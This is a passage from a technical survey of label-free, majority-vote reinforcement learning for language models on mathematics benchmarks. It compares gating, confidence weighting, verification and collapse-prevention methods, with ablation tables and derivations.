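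The effect is mild. For two pairs with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum of $w_i(1-\nu_i)$ is 0.488 at question A's temperature of 1.75. At question C's temperature of 0.56 (9 votes to 8), the sum is 0.465, about 5% less. All the scores equal 0.5 at the start of each step, so the weights are equal whatever the vote share. The temperature matters only once smaller updates within the step have changed the model.

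Even so, the ablation favours the rule. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the adaptive temperature and with a constant temperature of 2, changing nothing else. The adaptive temperature scored 45.8% on AMC and 73.3% on MATH-500, compared with 42.0% and 72.3% for the constant one. The AMC difference is about three of the benchmark's 83 questions. Because the rule changes each update so little, some of the gain may be luck, and a replication with several random seeds would help. Plain TTRL scored 44.8% and 70.9%, so the full method beat it by only one point on AMC.

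Some of that lead comes from a different part of the method, the way PC-Dr.DPO picks its label. It measures how much more likely the latest training step has made each rollout, adds up these values for each answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total instead of the one with the most votes. With ordinary voting and the adaptive temperature, accuracy was 44.6% on AMC and 71.4% on MATH-500, close to TTRL on both.

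Across five models and six test sets, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 cases. Two of those 24 are ties on AIME 2025 in which every method collapsed, one with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the other with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the Qwen run, mentioned earlier, the vote share approached 1 on mostly wrong labels and accuracy fell to zero. The rising vote share would also have raised the temperature, making the method less conservative even as most of its labels were wrong.

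### SCOPE: confidence weights and several labels per question

A vote share is the fraction of rollouts that support an answer, so every rollout counts equally. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang et al., 2025) introduces SCOPE, a method that gives more weight to confident rollouts. SCOPE splits each solution into steps at blank lines. It averages token-level confidence within each step, then averages over the steps, so a long routine step counts no more than a short one. The answer whose rollouts have the largest total confidence becomes the label.

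Such weights can change the outcome only if the minority answer's advantage in average confidence, as a ratio, is larger than the majority's advantage in votes. In SCOPE's illustration, a wrong answer has 3 votes and the right one has 2, so the right answer's rollouts must be more than 1.5 times as confident on average. To reverse the 9-to-8 vote on question C, the minority would have to be more than 12.5% more confident than the majority. On question A, it would have to be more than seven times as confident.

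SCOPE also lets one question have several labels. It divides the rollouts into subgroups. For each subgroup, it draws a sample with replacement from all the rollouts and chooses a label by a confidence-weighted vote on that sample. Rollouts that match their subgroup's label receive a reward. If the votes ignored confidence and each sample had 32 rollouts, the runner-up would win about 40% of the votes on question C, 12% on question B and almost none on question A. An answer that narrowly loses the overall vote therefore still receives some of the reward. The drawback is that two rollouts with the same answer can receive different rewards because they are in different subgroups.

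The program chooses the subgroup size for each question by balancing two scores. The first is the fraction of rollouts that match their label. The second, meant to encourage variety, is the number of distinct labels divided by the number of subgroups. But a single group containing every rollout gets the maximum second score of 1, because it has one label, even though it has no variety. The whole procedure adds about 10% to the computation.

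Removing each part separately gives a clear picture of what it contributes:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 / 2025, % | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 / 2025, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| TTRL | 16.5 / 9.9 | 47.1 / 27.4 |
| Confidence weights only | 16.7 / 11.1 | 47.9 / 26.9 |
| Subgroups only | 20.4 / 11.8 | 47.7 / 28.4 |
| Both (SCOPE) | 22.5 / 14.9 | 52.7 / 31.0 |

Confidence weights alone added 0.4 points to TTRL on average, subgroups alone added 1.8, and the two together added 5.1. The two versions with only one of these changes never differ by much more than 3.3 points, the value of one AIME question. On average over four mathematics tests, SCOPE outscored TTRL by 1.8 to 4.4 points across four models.

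Gains in label accuracy did not bring proportional gains in test scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a confidence-weighted vote with a single group raised label accuracy during training from TTRL's 25.4% to 29.6%, and subgroups of varying size raised it only slightly further, to 30.7%. In the ablation, however, confidence weights without subgroups barely changed the model's AIME 2024 score. Adding subgroups, which spread the reward over more than one answer, improved the score more.

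### CoRE: support among lines of reasoning

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) adds a third kind of evidence, the similarity of the written reasoning. The method links every pair of rollouts that give the same answer, and no others. A link is stronger if the two solutions share more text fragments and if the model wrote both with high token-level confidence.

The program then gives each rollout an equal share of a fixed total and repeatedly moves some of it towards the rollouts with the strongest support, until nearly all of it rests on one answer. Larger groups start with more, so this procedure begins as a majority vote. A correct group of $n$ rollouts can overturn a wrong group of $m$ only if its average link strength $c^*$ is high enough compared with that of the wrong group, $c_w$:

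$$c^*>\frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_w.$$

With 8 correct rollouts against 24 wrong ones, the links in the correct group must be 3.3 times as strong as those in the wrong group. Similarity in the rollouts' reasoning can't achieve this alone, because CoRE's settings keep link strength between 0.55 and 1 before confidence is included, so the ratio is at most 1.8. If the correct rollouts' average log probability per token is higher by $\delta$, confidence lowers the required ratio by a factor of $e^{\delta/0.25}$, so a difference of about 0.3 is enough to bring it below 1.

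Rollouts that give the winning answer earn a reward graded by how well they fit with the others in that group, and all other rollouts earn nothing. Each question is also weighted by how closely linked its winning group is. This weight hardly depends on the vote share. For equally similar solutions, it is proportional to $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rollouts in the winning group. This factor is 0.96 for the 28 winning rollouts on question A and 0.89 for the 9 on question C.

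Mehrish and Vascon compared four reward rules, using the same training procedure, across seven models and six question sets with three random seeds each. Averaged over all 42 combinations, the gains over the untrained models were:

| Reward rule | Average gain, points |
|---|---:|
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 20.4 |
| Reasoning similarity only | 19.4 |
| Confidence-weighted vote only | 20.5 |
| Both (CoRE) | 21.7 |

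As with SCOPE, confidence alone made almost no difference, and only the combination helped. CoRE's 1.3-point advantage over TTRL is small and uneven. CoRE scored higher than TTRL in 13 of 14 cases when trained on the two hardest levels of MATH-500 separately, but on the full set it scored lower with six of the seven models, usually by less than a point.

On 128 MATH questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CoRE found the right answer to 10 that the majority vote got wrong and missed 4 that the vote got right. In most of the 10 cases, the leading "answer" was an empty box or repetitive text, and a confidence-weighted vote also found the right answer. A simple rule that excludes invalid answers might therefore produce much of the same improvement. The reasoning links made the difference in only one case, a geometry problem on which 14 of 64 rollouts gave 35° and 8 gave the correct 75°, with nearly equal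 confidence.

### Gates and weights in the same experiment

Comparing results across these studies is difficult, because they use different models, training questions and baselines. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SpeCal*, tested a gate and a smooth weight in the same set-up. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests:

| Method | Qwen3-8B-Base, % | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, % |
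|---|---:|---:|
| SCRL (gate and negative labels) | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| TTRL | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| SpeCal (smooth weights) | 45.6 | 50.3 |

SCRL did worse than no gate at all, but the test may have been unfair to it. Tang and colleagues sampled only 8 rollouts per question. If they kept SCRL's original settings, no answer could have received a negative label, because that required a vote share below 0.125 and a single vote out of 8 is already 0.125. Yan and colleagues had found that SCRL without negative labels scores below TTRL. On three tests of science and general reasoning, SCRL also averaged 50.0% with the DeepSeek model, far above TTRL's 36.5%, though it was slightly behind TTRL with the Qwen model.

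SpeCal computes its weights from the model's internal activations, so it doesn't test weighting by agreement either. It gives more influence to questions where those activations vary between rollouts, as long as the variation isn't too scattered. Tang and colleagues did not include RESTRAIN or DARE because the code for those methods had not been released. So there is still no controlled comparison of a vote gate with a smooth weight based on the same votes.

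Many methods use both weighting and cutoffs. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), EMPO groups answers by meaning and rewards each response based on the size of its group. It also discards questions on which the answers vary too little or too much.

### Confident mistakes

Weights based on agreement give confident wrong answers the most influence, and a gate also lets them through, but the amount of influence differs. In the earlier invented set of 100 questions, the model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 on 10 questions. Those questions account for 10% of the labels without a gate or weighting. Weighting each label by its vote share raises their part of the total weight to about 12%, while a gate at 0.8 raises it to 20%. The gate still has the lowest error rate overall, with about 20% of its labels wrong, compared with 23% of the weight under smooth weighting and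 24% of the labels with neither.

None of the methods can do much if the 28 rollouts on question A are wrong and the other 4 are right. RESTRAIN would reinforce the wrong answer somewhat less than TTRL, but if the starting model had voted the same way, question A would keep a weight of 0.97 throughout training, compared with 0.36 for question C. Freezing the weights stops an early error from gaining influence but doesn't reduce its initial influence. CoRE would need the links between the 4 correct rollouts to be nine times as strong as those in the majority. Even if the correct rollouts had the greatest possible advantage in similarity, their typical token probability would have to be about 1.5 times the majority's, which is impossible if the majority's is above 0.67. Mehrish and Vascon accept that confidence fails when the model is systematically overconfident in wrong answers.

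As a safeguard, PC-Dr.DPO stores the rollouts on a question when they all agree. If a later vote favours another answer, it trains the model on the stored solutions instead. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, presumably because most of the stored answers were right. But if a unanimous answer was wrong, the same rule would undo a later correction.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2026) is about this kind of failure, in which a model rewards its own confident mistakes. Its method, RLER, adjusts the balance between hard and soft rewards during training, but it also estimates those rewards with an ensemble of models and uses the models' disagreement to choose training examples. The ensemble can expose an error that one model repeats in nearly every rollout, if the other models don't share it.

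## The case against trusting strong agreement

A vote gate keeps only the labels with strong agreement. If confident mistakes do the most harm, the gate keeps the most harmful ones. A wrong answer with 9 votes out of 32 may lose the next vote, but one with 31 is unlikely to.

An audit in *TRUER* (2026) fits this view. It compares the rewards from a TTRL run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 to the rewards that the correct answers would have produced. In every stretch of training, most of the errors were rewards for wrong answers rather than missing rewards for right ones, and in the last stretch this share was 82%. After training, models still found some of the right answers within 32 attempts, but wrong answers got more votes.

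### A model that answered 1 to everything

Ye and colleagues recorded an extreme case when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 8 rollouts per question. By the last 50 steps, nearly every rollout ended in the answer 1, which is correct for only about 2.4% of the questions. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

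The reward seems to have included one point for a readable answer and one for matching the majority, for a maximum of 2. If so, an average of 1.996 means that at least 99.6% of rollouts matched the majority. With 8 rollouts per question, at least 96% of the questions must have been unanimous. Any threshold on vote share or vote margin, even one requiring unanimity, would therefore have let almost every question through, though Ye and colleagues did not test such a gate.

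Once the rollouts are unanimous, they all have an advantage of zero. An open gate then does no further harm, but nothing in the training undoes the earlier harm either.

Ye and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model in which each answer $k$ has a bias $b_k$ that raises or lowers its probability on all questions at once. If a question has $G$ rollouts and $a_i$ is the answer of rollout $i$, GRPO changes the bias by an amount proportional to

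$$\Delta b_k\propto\frac1G\sum_{i:\,a_i=k}A_i.$$

Every advantage in this sum is positive for the majority answer, so that answer's bias rises. This makes the answer more likely on other questions too, and if it wins the vote there, its bias rises again. Training on true answers would reverse this, because a rollout answering 1 would lose probability on every question where 1 is wrong. Majority labels stop correcting the bias once 1 wins the vote on those questions.

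The argument explains how a collapse can sustain itself if one answer wins more votes across a batch than the others and keeps its lead. Since that lead is an assumption, the argument does not prove that every run must collapse.

Most of the change occurred in the few tokens of the final answer, whose probabilities moved away from the original model's much faster than those of the reasoning tokens. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a sum was −5/3 and then wrote 1 in the answer box. A gate that averages token-level confidence over a whole solution might also have missed the problem, because the reasoning still looked normal.

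The remedy, Outcome-Masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to the answer. The vote still sets the reward, with each answer rewarded by its share of the votes. To estimate these shares better, the method prompts the model with pairs of its own solutions to produce a short final answer, which turns 8 rollouts into 64 votes with little extra compute.

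With this method, accuracy stayed steady through ten passes over the training questions, while with ordinary majority voting it fell to nearly zero. The collapse returned when Ye and colleagues removed the masking but kept the graded rewards. Training was stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of their usual weight, but it declined slowly at one half and collapsed at three quarters.

A larger model delayed the problem but did not remove it. Under majority voting, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, whereas with OM-GRPO it finished at 80.3%. More rollouts also did little to help in runs without the pairwise comparisons, where average scores were 34.4% with 8 rollouts, 34.7% with 16 and 34.4% with 64. This would be expected if many of the errors occurred because the model's most probable answer was wrong, since extra samples only confirm that answer, as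 Wang and colleagues point out.

Models can also lose correct answers in less extreme runs. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by majority vote on five test sets, the average accuracy of single answers rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, but the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in several attempts fell from 46.3% to 37.0%.

### Questions that got worse

A model's average accuracy can rise even as it starts giving wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for this by tracking every question through TTRL training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B.

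A question is "degraded" if at least half of its rollouts were right across the first three checkpoints and that fraction was more than 0.2 lower across the last five. It is "learned" if fewer than 15% were right across the first three and at least half were right across the last five. On AIME 2025 and MATH-500 together, 21.6% of questions were degraded and 0.7% were learned. The models answered another 44.5% reliably throughout.

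These definitions exaggerate the contrast. Lin and colleagues classify a question that improves from 40% to 90% as "no significant change" rather than as learned. Much of the benefit of majority voting may come from such questions.

The result also depends heavily on one model, Llama. On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions were degraded for Llama, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, about four fifths of all degraded questions must come from Llama's run on MATH-500.

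That run is hard to interpret. On the degraded questions, the fraction of correct rollouts fell by 0.63 on average. Another 36.4% of questions started with almost no correct rollouts and ended with fewer than half correct, and only 2.8% stayed reliably correct. At most about 45% of Llama's rollouts could therefore have been correct at the end, yet its reported accuracy on the same questions rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The reported accuracy may come from an earlier checkpoint. The run also seems to have gone unusually badly, since Du and colleagues report 59.6% for plain TTRL with the same model and test set, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports 61.6%. The amount of damage is therefore uncertain, although Qwen2.5-7B also had far more degraded questions than learned ones on MATH-500 (13.8% against 0.6%).

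The timing of the losses matters for gates. On the MATH-500 questions that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the early period when the right answer can still win the Correct-Answer Extinction Window. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME questions. Once a model lost the right answer to a question, it rarely recovered it.

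The contest they describe, in which a plausible wrong answer gradually pushes out the right one, can't fully explain Llama's degraded questions. The fraction of correct answers on these questions fell by 0.63 on average, so it must have averaged at least 0.63 at the start, which means the right answer usually began with a clear majority. Training on those votes should have strengthened the right answer. The decline probably began with updates from other questions, as in the collapse to 1.

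### When labels stop changing

Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate $F$ as a warning sign that requires no answer key. It is the fraction of a question's last five votes that produced a different pseudo-label from the vote before. In their runs, the flip rate peaked early and then dropped before accuracy visibly fell. However, it also drops when the votes settle on the right answer, so it can show that a consensus has formed but not whether the consensus is correct.

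TTRL-Guard uses the flip rate $F$ and the vote share to adjust training in three ways. It multiplies the loss on each question by $1-0.5F$, which weakens the update while the label is unstable. If $F$ is above 0.3 and the vote share is above 0.6, the weight falls by another 30%, because a large majority for a label that keeps changing is suspicious. For example, two changes in the last five votes give $F=0.4$, so with a vote share of 0.7 the weight is $0.8\times0.7=0.56$. A question that has never been contested ($F$ has never exceeded 0.3) gets a 15% reduction for a limited number of steps if its average vote share is above 0.6. As a label settles, $F$ falls and the weight rises, so the first two reductions do little to restrain a wrong answer that has already become the stable label.

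TTRL-Guard also gives some credit to large minorities while $F$ is above 0.3. It mixes in a second loss that treats any other answer with at least 8 of the 32 training rollouts as correct, and the proportion of this loss grows with $F$ up to a maximum of 0.3. The runner-up on question C qualifies, with 8 votes against 9, but the runner-up on question B has only 7 votes and does not. If the proportion is $0.3F$, two label changes in five votes raise the advantage of question C's runner-up from −0.63 to about −0.34, and five changes raise it to about +0.08. The rule rewards wrong minorities as well as right ones, and raising the maximum proportion above 0.3 lowered accuracy.

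The last rule nearly reverses a vote gate, because it withholds training when agreement is high. The program may skip a question if all of these conditions hold:

- The flip rate has exceeded 0.3 at some point.
- At least five votes are on record.
- The average vote share over the last five votes is above 0.5.

It skips such a question with probability 0.7, and skips at most a quarter of the questions at any step. The label can still change through the occasional updates. Some of these labels will be correct, but skipping those questions does little harm if the model already answers them reliably.

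This rule does not apply to an error that was dominant from the start. If the 28 rollouts on question A are wrong and the same answer has won every vote, the question has never been contested, so TTRL-Guard applies only the temporary 15% reduction.

### What TTRL-Guard achieved

The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. It includes SCOPE, the method that uses confidence weights and several labels per question.

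| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, % | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, % | Qwen3-4B, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |
| TTRL with the skipping rule only | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

SCOPE did slightly better than TTRL-Guard on Llama, scoring 61.7% to 57.3% on MATH-500 and 38.7% to 36.8% on AMC. Lin and colleagues attribute this to sharper performance on questions the model could already solve, rather than better protection of those it couldn't. The two methods were almost level on Qwen3-4B. TTRL-Guard was clearly ahead on Qwen2.5-7B, but about two thirds of its improvement over TTRL came from AIME 2025, where its score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of two or three questions.

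The skipping rule alone raised the averages by 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is modest evidence that training less on questions with strong agreement can help a model.

TTRL-Guard reduced the share of questions that got worse much more than it raised accuracy. Including milder declines, this share fell from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 81.0% to 82.0%.

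The method adds little training time. Each training step took 3.8% longer with Llama but 29.3% less time with Qwen2.5-7B, because skipping questions saves computation. The method works best when the model starts with an accuracy of about 30% to 70%. Below that range there may be no right answers to protect, and above it few questions are at risk. Lin and colleagues warn that settings chosen for one dataset may harm results on another, which is a problem for anyone without an answer key to tune them with.

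### Searching outside the dominant answer

Another approach is to test whether an answer survives when the model's habits change. In Dual Consensus, Du and colleagues sample 16 rollouts from the current model and 16 from the temporary copy that they have trained away from its most probable tokens. If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are an answer's vote shares in the two samples, the label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

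$$S(a)=\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}.$$

Suppose a wrong answer gets 12 votes in the ordinary sample but only 2 from the altered copy, while the right answer gets 4 and 6. The wrong answer leads by 14 votes to 10, but the harmonic mean of its vote shares is 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the right answer, so the right answer becomes the label. Rollouts that give this answer earn 1, and those that give the original majority answer still earn 0.5.

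This adds evidence about how robust an answer is, and it works for any question whose answers a program can compare. But an answer scores zero unless it gets votes in both samples. If all 16 ordinary rollouts agree on a wrong answer, no other answer can win, however many votes it gets from the altered copy. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce an error when both samples share it. Their proof that it finds the right answer assumes that the alteration suppresses the wrong answer far more than the right one.

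With training on the test questions, the method averaged 34.5% accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 31.2% for TTRL, and beat TTRL by 1.1 to 1.5 points for three Qwen models. In a separate experiment on a large training set, replacing the harmonic mean with an ordinary majority vote lowered the average for Qwen3-8B-Base only from 56.3% to 56.0%, so most of the method's benefit seems to come from its other parts.

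The main drawback is that every question needs a second set of rollouts. The strength of the alteration also needs careful tuning. On the same five tests, Dual Consensus averaged 55.3% at a third of the chosen strength and 54.5% at five thirds of it, both below TTRL's 55.5%.

### Checking answers with code

Dual Consensus still relies on the model's own outputs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds outside evidence by running code. A language model turns each rollout's calculation into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as five votes instead of one.

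On question C, a single successful check would put the 8-vote answer ahead of the 9-vote one. On question A, even if the 4 minority rollouts are right and all pass, and none of the 28 wrong ones do, the right answer still loses by 20 votes to 28. It would win only if the weight were more than 7.

A larger weight is also risky because the checks are unreliable. The small model that writes the programs judged only about 73% to 75% of rollouts correctly, and only 25% to 39% of the rollouts that passed were right. Still, those figures imply that a passing rollout was about twice as likely to be right as an average one, which explains why giving passing rollouts extra votes helped more than discarding every rollout that failed. A program can catch an arithmetic error, but if it repeats a misreading of the question, it will confirm the wrong answer.

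The method scored higher than TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three test sets, and raised the models' averages by 1.5 to 2.9 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a gain of between one and two questions. Scores also improved somewhat when each model checked its own rollouts, so the gain does not come only from a second model's knowledge.

With 64 rollouts per question, the checks increased generated tokens by 61% and training time by about a quarter. But 16 checked rollouts reached 20.0% on AIME 2024, still above TTRL's result with 64, and used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL. Good checks can therefore replace some of the sampling.

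The approach applies wherever a tool can test an answer. On logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, using a constraint solver as the checker raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, whereas TTRL lowered it to 48.6%. On easy questions the checks rarely change the label, and a very weak checking model can make the labels less stable than those from a plain vote.

### Requiring a proof

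In *JURY-RL*, the most common answer earns a positive reward only if it can be verified in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Sending only that answer to Lean saves computation, since each question needs just one verification, but it means that a correct minority answer can't earn the reward for a proof.

If verification fails, the method slightly penalises the majority and rewards each of the other rollouts according to how common its answer is among them. GRPO then rescales these rewards, which can make their effect large. On question A, the advantages with a proof are the same as in TTRL. Without a proof, the signs reverse, and the 4 minority rollouts get +2.65 each. A vote gate would treat the two cases identically. But if all 32 rollouts agreed, every advantage would be zero with or without a proof.

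A right answer can fail verification, because the program first has to translate the question into Lean, and either the translation or the search for a proof can fail. 84.5% of the answers that passed were right, and 88.0% of the right answers passed. A language model acting as judge approved more of the right answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it approved were right.

Ye and colleagues report the same baseline scores for the same models and tests, so their results are directly comparable. The table gives average accuracy over nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability:

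| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, % | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, % | Qwen2.5-7B, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proved majorities only, no reward otherwise | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| OM-GRPO | 35.2 | 31.2 | 43.3 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The second row is a simple gate that depends on a proof instead of a vote. It beat majority voting on two of the three models but scored lower than JURY-RL on all three, so the training signal on unproved questions seems to matter. OM-GRPO came within 0.7 points of JURY-RL without any outside check, which suggests that much of the benefit in these tests comes from avoiding collapse.

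*JURY-RL* also reports a version that rewards majority answers even when they are unproved. It averaged 28.3% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 34.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, and Ye and colleagues conclude that such rewards accelerate collapse. But by their formula, this version gives exactly the same rewards as ordinary majority voting, which scored 32.6% and 41.4%. The scores probably differ because the paper reports collapsing baselines at their best checkpoint, before the decline.

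Formal proof suits mathematics and other subjects that people can state precisely enough for a computer to check, but it offers little help with an essay or a medical diagnosis.

### Why a gate might still help early

A gate may keep a wrong answer with a narrow lead from becoming dominant, but it can't correct one that already is. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers. On question C, where a single vote decides which answer TTRL reinforces, SCRL's gate would give neither answer a positive label until one was clearly ahead.

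Lin and colleagues' data partly support this defence. Early in training, the wrong answer had less than half the votes on roughly 30% of the questions that later counted as degraded. A threshold of one half would have withheld the reward on those questions but rewarded the wrong answer on the other 70%. SCRL's threshold of 0.375 would have rewarded the wrong answer on at least as many.

A gate could also protect questions indirectly, by keeping unreliable labels for other questions in the batch from affecting them. This matters if much of the damage spreads from one question to another, as Llama's results suggest. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* disputes how often this happens, arguing that such errors mostly cancel out.

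SCRL's stable run on Minerva is the best evidence that a gated method can prevent a collapse, although its negative labels may partly explain that stability. The simple gates that Pan and colleagues tested improved the labels only early in training.

A training program could use a vote gate while votes are still split among several answers and TTRL-Guard's skipping rule once they have converged on one. Lin and colleagues compared their method with SCOPE and CoVerRL but not with a vote gate, so their results do not show whether the combination would work better than either rule alone.

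## What a stricter threshold costs, and whether it should move

A stricter gate gives cleaner labels but fewer of them. FixMatch lost few images at a threshold of 0.95, but small language models' answers to hard mathematics questions agree much less often, so an equally strict gate would leave little to train on. For a model already trained on DAPO-MATH, *RESTRAIN* reports that the chance of a correct majority fell almost linearly as the number of votes behind it fell, so there is no obvious place to put the threshold.

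### The threshold sweep in ScPO

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off directly in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. Their method, ScPO, trains a model in rounds on pairs of rollouts, using a form of DPO. In the mathematics experiments, Llama-3 8B answers each question 8 times. Each pair consists of a preferred rollout with the most common answer and a rejected rollout with the least common answer. ScPO keeps the pair only if the preferred answer has at least 4 of the 8 votes.

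Each pair also gets a weight $w=(n_+-n_-)/8$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of votes for the preferred and rejected answers. Votes of 5, 2 and 1 give a weight of 0.5. The runner-up's votes don't affect the weight, so a close vote of 4, 3 and 1 gets the same weight (0.375) as a clearer vote of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A 4–4 tie passes the gate but has a weight of zero.

With $\pi_t$ for the model at the start of the round, $|y^+|$ for the length of the preferred rollout in tokens and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss on a pair is

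$$\mathcal L=-w\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^-\mid x)}\right)+\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}\right],\qquad\beta=0.5.$$

The part with $\sigma$ improves when the preferred rollout gains probability relative to the rejected one. This could happen even while both become less likely, so the last term also rewards the model for making the preferred rollout more likely in absolute terms.

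Prasad and colleagues varied the threshold in the first round on MATH and checked the pairs against the true answers. The accuracy gap in the table is the accuracy of the preferred rollouts minus that of the rejected ones. Multiplying the gap by the number of pairs gives the surplus, which is the number of pairs where only the preferred rollout is right minus the number where only the rejected one is right.

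| Minimum vote share | Votes needed | Accuracy gap, points | Pairs | Surplus | Test accuracy, % |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | – | – | – | – | 14.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 18 | 6,700 | 1,210 | 15.4 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 8 | 44 | 2,400 | 1,060 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 8 | 57 | 1,800 | 1,030 | 17.4 |
| 0.7 | 6 of 8 | 68 | 700 | 480 | 14.8 |

Accuracy rose until the threshold reached 0.5, then fell almost to the level of the untrained model. This may be because raising the threshold first removed pairs of little use, then removed good ones. Assuming each smaller set of pairs is part of the larger one, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 removed 4,900 pairs with an accuracy gap of only about 4 points, which could teach the model very little about correctness. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 removed 1,100 pairs with a gap of about 50 points, nearly as good as the average pair used at 0.5.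 Prasad and colleagues suspect that the fewer than 700 remaining pairs were too few and too uniform to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

Other differences between the runs may have contributed. Each run made ten passes over its pairs, so the strictest threshold also meant about 60% fewer updates than 0.5. The questions may also have differed. The 6,700 pairs at 0.1 match the number of original training questions, but two thirds of the 1,800 pairs at 0.5 came from additional questions that ScPO has a model write. The table has one score per threshold, and with 5,000 test questions, chance shifts each score by about half a point. The best threshold could therefore be 0.3 or 0.5, but the fall at 0.7 is too large to explain this way.

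The extra questions help replace the training data lost to a strict gate. Only about 600 of the 6,700 original MATH questions yielded a usable pair at a threshold of one half. The same gate removed new questions on which the model had no consistent answer, and the rest added 1,200 pairs, tripling the total. After two rounds, ScPO reached 63.9% on GSM8K and 19.7% on MATH, compared with 64.3% and 20.3% for similar training on true answers. Low coverage is less of a problem when more questions are easy to get than when training on a fixed test set, as in TTRL.

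Weighting the pairs also helped, since accuracy was 1.0 to 2.5 points lower in both rounds on both datasets when the same pairs had equal weights. So a gate and a graded weight can work together, but the advantage didn't always hold under majority voting. With 8 answers per MATH test question, the model trained for two rounds with equal weights scored a point higher.

### Why near-unanimous questions teach less under GRPO

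In ScPO, strong agreement makes a question count for more. A vote of 7 to 1 gives a weight of 0.75, the highest possible when the rejected answer comes from the same 8 rollouts. GRPO has the opposite tendency. Let $f$ be the model's probability of giving the majority answer, and treat each rollout as either giving that answer or not. The average push on the parameters is then

$$fA^+\,\nabla_\theta\log f+(1-f)A^-\,\nabla_\theta\log(1-f)=\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

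The update raises the log-odds of the majority answer with a strength of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, where $f$ is the fraction of rollouts that give that answer. With 32 rollouts, the strength is 0.50 when 16 agree, 0.43 at 24, 0.33 at 28, 0.17 at 31 and zero at 32. Pan and colleagues derive the same factor for training a model to judge solutions.

In GRPO, a very strict gate reduces both the number of questions and the amount the model can learn from each. A gate at 0.9 would require 29 votes. It would exclude all the questions that can change the model most, and even the most useful question it let through would have only 58% of the maximum strength. A question at the 0.375 threshold used by Yan and colleagues has 97% of the maximum strength.

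ScPO has a related problem when all 8 rollouts agree, because there is no answer to reject. The program therefore samples 8 more rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. One advantage of GRPO is that a question that fails the gate gets a new vote the next time it comes up, while in ScPO it has to wait for the next round.

### Steering agreement into the middle

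If a model learns most from questions with moderate agreement, moving other questions into that range should help. *Hi-TTRL* does this by changing the rollouts instead of dropping questions. It first samples 16 rollouts. If the leading answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes, the model trains on those 16. Otherwise, it samples 16 more, each of which continues from a hint, the opening of a solution written by the model itself. The final vote then covers all 32.

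The program draws a hint $h$ with probability roughly proportional to $\pi(h\mid x)^{\alpha}$. When agreement is weak, $\alpha$ is 4, which favours the most likely openings. All 16 new rollouts share one 512-token hint, which pulls them towards one line of reasoning. When agreement is strong, $\alpha$ is 0.25, which makes unusual openings more likely, and the program splits the rollouts among four 256-token hints.

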